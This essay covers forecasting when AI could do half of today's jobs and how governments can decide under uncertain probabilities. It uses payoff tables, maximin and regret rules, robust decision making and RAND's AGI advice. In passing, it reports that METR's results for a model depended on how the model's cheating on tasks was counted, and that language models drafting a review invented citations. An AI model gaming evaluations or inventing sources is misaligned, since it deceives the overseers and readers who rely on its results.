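Each line prevents a misunderstanding. The threshold specifies OECD countries, which are mostly rich, because "half of all jobs" would otherwise include a lot of farm work elsewhere. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion asked another which people the 50% in Ord's example covered, and noted that about a quarter of the world's workers were in agriculture in 2019.

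Forecasters can easily leave the condition unclear even to themselves. In its August update, the AI Futures Project said its documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, while some of the authors had assumed there would be none. It now forecasts what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The invented forecaster gives a 20% chance of a long stoppage early enough to affect her 2035 figure. If one occurred, she would lower that figure from 35% to 20%. Her overall probability for 2035 is therefore 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 20%, or 32%.

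She also publishes what each of her models implies and how much weight she gives it.

| | Trend in AI abilities | Record of earlier technologies | Something else | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| By the end of 2030 | 16% | 2% | 7% | 10% |
| By 2035 | 56% | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| By 2040 | 76% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| By 2050 | 88% | 30% | 45% | 62% |
| By 2100 | 96% | 60% | 75% | 81% |
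| After 2100 | 2% | 20% | 20% | 11% |
| Never | 2% | 20% | 5% | 8% |

The combined column is an average weighted by her trust in each model. For 2035 it is 0.5 × 56% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 20%, or 35%. A reader who trusts only the trend can use 56% instead, and one who trusts only the record of earlier technologies can use 10%. The "something else" column is her guess at what to believe if both models are wrong, labeled so that readers don't mistake it for a calculation.

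Finally, she says what would change her estimate. She will check whether, by the end of 2027, AI systems can complete month-long paid projects in three occupations outside software, with an 80% success rate. She gives this a 40% chance if the trend model is right and a 10% chance otherwise, which makes 25% overall. If it happens, the trend model's weight rises from 50% to 80%, and her figure for 2035 rises to about 48%. If it doesn't, the weight falls to 40% and the figure to about 31%. The average of these two figures, weighted by their probabilities, should equal her current estimate, and it does (0.25 × 48% + 0.75 × 31% is about 35%). The typical change is 7 points, which she reports as a minimum because other evidence will also come in.

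When a forecaster updates her report, she should compare the same figures in the old and new versions and separate new evidence from changes to her methods. In April 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project listed newly tested models and METR's new test suite as separate reasons for moving its forecast dates earlier.

Most people won't read the full report, so the forecaster should also write the sentence she wants them to repeat: "If nobody halts AI development, there is about a one-in-three chance that AI will be able to do half of today's jobs in rich countries by the end of 2035, an even chance by 2040, and an 8% chance that it never will."

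## How can decisions be made when the probabilities are not trusted?

A government may doubt that there is a one-in-three chance of AI doing half of today's jobs by 2035, but it still has to write next year's budget. How much its doubts matter depends on its options. In Gilboa and Marinacci's example of the smoker and the five heart-disease calculators, the smoker turns down an insurance policy because one website gives his risk as 25%, while the agent cites another that gives 53%. Suppose the policy pays $10,000 if he develops heart disease. At a price of $2,000, the policy is a good buy on average under all five estimates, so he doesn't need to know which one is right. At $4,000, it is a good buy under two of them and a bad buy under the other three.

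### How much precision a choice needs

Suppose the government has three options. It can start a full programme of retraining, unemployment insurance and safety testing now. It can prepare in stages, starting small and expanding when AI begins to take over more work. Or it can wait. The invented scores in this table show how well each option turns out, and higher is better.

| | Early arrival (by the end of 2032) | Middle (2033–2040) | Late (after 2040, or never) |
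|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Prepare in stages | 35 | 55 | 60 |
| Wait | 0 | 50 | 70 |

The forecaster who wrote the previous section's worked report gives these periods probabilities of roughly 20%, 30% and 50%. The expected score for acting now is 0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.5 × 40, or 47. Preparing in stages scores 53.5 and waiting scores 50. She would therefore recommend preparing in stages, the sort of hedge Ord advises for people with broad timelines.

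Now suppose nobody trusts her 20%. If we keep the middle period at 30% and call the probability of early arrival p, the expected scores are

act now: 43 + 20p

prepare in stages: 58.5 − 25p

wait: 64 − 70p.

Preparing in stages is best whenever p is between about 12% and 34%. If a forecaster says "15 to 30%", the government therefore gains nothing for this decision by asking her for a single number. Preparing in stages would be only slightly worse than the best option if p were a little outside the 12% to 34% range. At 40%, for example, it would score 48.5, compared with 51 for acting now.

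The range depends on the other inputs. An estimate of 15 to 30% settles the choice only if the probability of the middle period is between about 22% and 43%. And if waiting scored −100 instead of 0 when AI arrived early, preparing in stages would beat waiting at any p above about 4%. A government that doesn't know how badly an unprepared country would suffer may learn more by studying that than by commissioning another forecast of when AI will arrive.

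### Rules for choosing without probabilities

Some decision rules use no probabilities. The worst-case rule, also called maximin, picks the option whose lowest score is highest. Here that is acting now, which never scores below 40. Minimax regret, which Savage proposed, uses how far each option scores below the best one in the same case. If AI arrives early, preparing in stages scores 35 and acting now scores 60, so preparing in stages has a regret of 25. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is preparing in stages.

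| Rule | Which option it picks | Choice here | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Highest minimum score | Act now (40, against 35 for stages and 0 for waiting) | It ignores every other case, however likely |
| Minimax regret | Smallest maximum regret | Stages (25, against 30 for acting now and 60 for waiting) | Adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result |
| Hurwicz's rule | Highest weighted average of best and worst scores | Act now, or wait if the best score gets more than 80% of the weight | It ignores all scores in between, and someone has to choose the weight |
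| Equal weights | Highest average score | A tie between acting now and stages, at 50 | It depends on how someone divides the cases |

These defects can be serious. If preparing in stages scored 1,000 in both the middle and late cases, an official using the worst-case rule would still act now, because 40 is more than 35. Under minimax regret, adding a crash programme that scored 70, 20 and 10 in the three cases would switch the choice to acting now, even though the programme's largest regret of 60 rules it out. The programme raises the best early score to 70, which raises the largest regret for stages to 35, above the 30 for acting now. Under equal weights, splitting "late" into "after 2040" and "never" breaks the tie, giving 52.5 for stages and 47.5 for acting now.

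In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise called maxmin expected utility, the cautious rule that Elga conceded his argument couldn't exclude. A decision-maker who follows it chooses the option whose lowest expected score across her credal set is highest. If early arrival has a probability of 15% to 30% and the middle period stays at 30%, the lowest expected scores are 46 for acting now, 51 for preparing in stages and 43 for waiting, so she prepares in stages.

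With a range of 5% to 60%, she would act now, because the lowest expected score for that option is 44, compared with 43.5 for stages. If she lowered the top of the range to 55%, she would go back to stages. The choice therefore depends on an endpoint of the range, which is usually the part she can defend least. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object that the rule gives extreme distributions too much weight and moderate ones too little. They also criticise a more permissive rule, which allows any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. With a range of 5% to 60%, that rule would allow all three options, so it would not help the government choose.

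The invented forecaster's models show what these rules can miss. If we spread her probabilities evenly within each period, her trend model gives a 32% chance of early arrival and a 44% chance of arrival in the middle period, while her model based on earlier technologies gives 5% and 15%.

| Expected score | Trend in AI abilities | Record of earlier technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 50.8 | 42.5 |
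| Prepare in stages | 49.8 | 58.0 |
| Wait | 38.8 | 63.5 |

Preparing in stages is a close second under the trend model and a reasonable second under the other, whereas acting now and waiting each do badly under one of them. Someone who considered only the best option under each model would therefore reject preparing in stages, even though it does fairly well under both.

### Robust decision making

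Researchers at RAND have developed a method for finding options like this. It grew partly out of an argument there about computer simulations of combat. In April 1982, as a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged their colleagues to predict the coming war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were for insight, and the sceptics wondered what insight anyone could get from models whose predictions nobody trusted.

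Robert Lempert and others at RAND later proposed using models to find out when a plan would fail. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this approach, called robust decision making, with using a model to describe a single best-estimate future. In an early study with four main steps, which Mogensen and Thorstad summarise, David Robalino and Lempert examined whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well as tax carbon.

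1. **List the options.** Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a technology subsidy and a combination of the two.
2. **Run many futures.** They simulated energy users who chose between technologies and affected one another's later choices. Many of the model's inputs were uncertain, so they set a plausible range for each one. A computer search then picked 1,611 combinations to represent a much larger number of possible futures.
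3. **Find where each option fails.** They identified the five inputs that mattered most to the decision and measured each policy's regret as those inputs varied. The combined policy could do better than a tax alone if energy users had different preferences and either new technologies became much cheaper with scale or people learned about them by adopting them.
4. **Revise.** They searched the full range of inputs for counterexamples to their conclusions. Analysts can use any they find to design new options or choose more revealing futures, and then repeat the process. In a flood-defence example from BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, the first round of analysis might suggest a configuration of walls that nobody had considered.

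The government preparing for AI could do the same. It might vary the arrival date, how much warning it gets and how long its programme takes to expand. Suppose it finds that preparing in stages fails mostly when AI arrives early and the expansion takes longer than the warning period. It could then pass the necessary laws and train the first staff now, which would cut the expansion from eighteen months to six. Say this raises the score for early arrival from 35 to 50 but lowers the other two scores by two points each, to 53 and 58.

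The revised option has the best worst-case score, at 50, and the smallest maximum regret, at 12. If the probability of arrival in the middle period is 30%, it also has the highest expected score whenever the probability of early arrival is between about 12% and 48%. That range is much wider than before, so the government can make the choice with a less precise forecast.

This is the method's main attraction. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says that the method aims to improve decisions, not predictions, and that the search for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. But there is little evidence that the method leads to better long-run results. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that it dates from around 2000, while many of the decisions it informs will take much longer than that to play out. Existing studies look at how decision-makers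 use and view its tools. The case for the method therefore rests mainly on its reasoning, which has a possible gap.

### Do probabilities come back in?

Users of robust decision making often look for an option that does well enough in a wide range of futures, a standard called robust satisficing. They have to decide what "well enough" means. In the original payoff table, if a score of 40 is enough, acting now passes in all three cases and each of the other options passes in two. If the government needs 55, preparing in stages passes in two cases and each of the others passes in one.

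Analysts also have to decide how to count futures. Suppose an analyst keeps the threshold at 55 but splits the early period into three two-year periods, which makes five cases in total. Acting now passes in three of them and preparing in stages passes in two, so acting now looks more robust, although nothing about AI has changed. Counting the cases gives each one equal weight, as a uniform probability distribution would.

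Mogensen and Thorstad find the same problem in a classic 1972 paper on robustness by Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues, who measured an initial decision by the share of acceptable long-run plans that it kept open. Rosenhead and his colleagues acknowledged that this was equivalent to giving every plan the same probability and scoring acceptable ones 1 and the rest 0. An analyst also makes a rough judgement of probability when she decides which futures are plausible enough to include. If robust decision making depends on such judgements, it still relies on the probabilities that its supporters distrust.

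Mogensen and Thorstad think this objection may be answerable. One possible reply is that a weight needn't be a probability. A committee can give each member one vote without believing that they are all equally likely to be right. Mogensen and Thorstad defend satisficing with a related comparison to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. But someone still has to choose the committee, and appointing three members with nearly identical views would change the result just as splitting the early period into three would.

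It is better to bring in probabilities at the end of the analysis, where everyone can see them. Robalino and Lempert mapped which policy was best for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departed from standard assumptions about learning and scale. The combined policy was preferable if both probabilities were moderate or high. Similarly, an analyst can advise the government to prepare in stages if the government thinks early arrival is between 12% and 34% likely. A minister who would never commit to a figure of 20% might accept that the probability lies in that range.

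The objection is partly right, since the minister does need some view about probability. But she only has to judge whether the probability is above or below a threshold, and she can see what would change her choice. Lempert and his colleagues also accept that when risks are well defined, analysts should use probabilities to look for the option with the highest expected value.

### RAND's advice on AGI

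In their 2026 review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising for one date. They think governments should prepare for early AGI the way defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also want more conditional forecasts. A minister who is told that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether her policy would change that chance.

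Different policies should respond to different evidence. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what unreleased AI systems can do, because a system that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. They would fund research steadily whatever the timeline. Governments can expand help for workers in response to job losses and falling wages, but they would need to build the systems for delivering it beforehand, which could take years of legislation and administration.

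They also recommend deciding in advance what should prompt a reassessment. For example, planners should revisit the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research.

Even these triggers need more detail. Two weeks of full-time work is about 80 hours, and METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol fall on both sides of that, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating. Before seeing the result, a government would have to specify the success rate, who runs the test and how to treat cheating. The trigger for AI research is harder to check because the AI companies hold most of the data.

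Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such thresholds as trip wires that set off an automatic response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, and no single result led to a dramatic change in policy. People dispute what a result means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. It therefore makes sense for a crossed threshold to start a review. However, a government can always use a review to argue that the threshold no longer matters. This would be harder if it had published its intended response and promised to explain any departure from it.

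The figures in this review are worth checking at their source. Language models did most of the drafting under the direction of human researchers, who found invented citations, outdated facts and overstated claims in the drafts. The researchers say each co-author checked every reference, and they take responsibility for any remaining errors. But the published version still wrongly treats adoption as part of the AI Impacts question on full automation of labour.

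### From "we cannot know" to "it will be fine"

The economist Tyler Cowen is often accused of treating uncertainty as a reason not to worry about AI. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argues that no one can foresee the long-run effects of such a radical technology, just as no one knew what printing or fossil fuels would change when they were new. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including human extinction, is unlikely. He also thinks that arguing about the future makes people too pessimistic, because destruction is much easier to describe than a world in which everything works. He concludes that we should "take the plunge", although he supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it.

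Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander says people made the same mistake about timelines for years, assuming advanced AI was a long way off because they had no idea when it would arrive.

Alexander considers three ways to make Cowen's argument work. The first is that major inventions have never wiped out humanity, so the base rate is close to zero. Alexander answers that someone could just as well count the times a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which would give a base rate near 100%. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so it has a 1% chance. Alexander responds by imagining a hundred-mile-long alien ship approaching Earth. The aliens might want to study us,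 convert us to their religion or buy uranium, but thinking of more harmless stories wouldn't make the ship safer. The third is that we should assume there is no danger until someone proves otherwise. Alexander says some doctors reasoned this way early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when they reassured people that there was no evidence of spread between humans, although nobody had studied it.

These are good replies. But here too Alexander says that total uncertainty about a claim means a probability of 50%, and that figure depends on how we list the outcomes, just as the 1% does.

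Cowen also has a better argument, which none of Alexander's three readings covers. He thinks the stability Americans are used to is ending anyway, so turning away from AI would also lead to an unknown future. He is right that refusing a technology has its own risks, but this doesn't show that going ahead is better. His case for going ahead relies on his expectation that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, which is a long-run forecast of the kind he says nobody can make.

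The payoff table gives a more general answer to the fallacy. Someone who waits because nobody can know when AI will arrive is acting as if early arrival had less than a 12% chance. She may be right, but she needs evidence, and not knowing when AI will arrive isn't evidence that it will arrive late.

### When any danger is enough

The opposite mistake is to treat a danger as decisive because nobody can put a number on it. In the table, someone who says we must act now because we can't rule out early arrival is behaving as if its chance were above 34%. Sarma and colleagues accept that being unprepared could be much worse than preparing too soon, but warn that this asymmetry can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. Excessive caution also does harm that is easy to overlook, such as rules that favour large companies over small ones and research that never gets done and so can't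 be counted. If the precautions restrict people's freedom, the government also has to justify them to those who doubt the danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor insist.

If a possible loss is large enough, its probability hardly affects the decision. If waiting scored −10,000 when AI arrived early, preparing in stages would beat waiting at any probability of early arrival above about one in 1,800. If the loss were infinite, any positive probability would be enough. Gilboa and Marinacci find this structure in Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument for living a religious life. Pascal didn't need a precise probability because the reward is infinite if God exists, which makes a religious life the better choice for anyone who gives God's existence any positive probability.

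But the same reasoning supports any other action with some chance of an infinite benefit, even one that conflicts with the first. A pause in AI development might prevent human extinction, or, as in DiGiovanni's example, it might raise the risk by helping developers who ignore the pause. A tiny chance of preventing extinction can't be enough to justify a pause, because a pause also has a tiny chance of causing extinction. Deciding whether to pause requires judging which effect is more likely.
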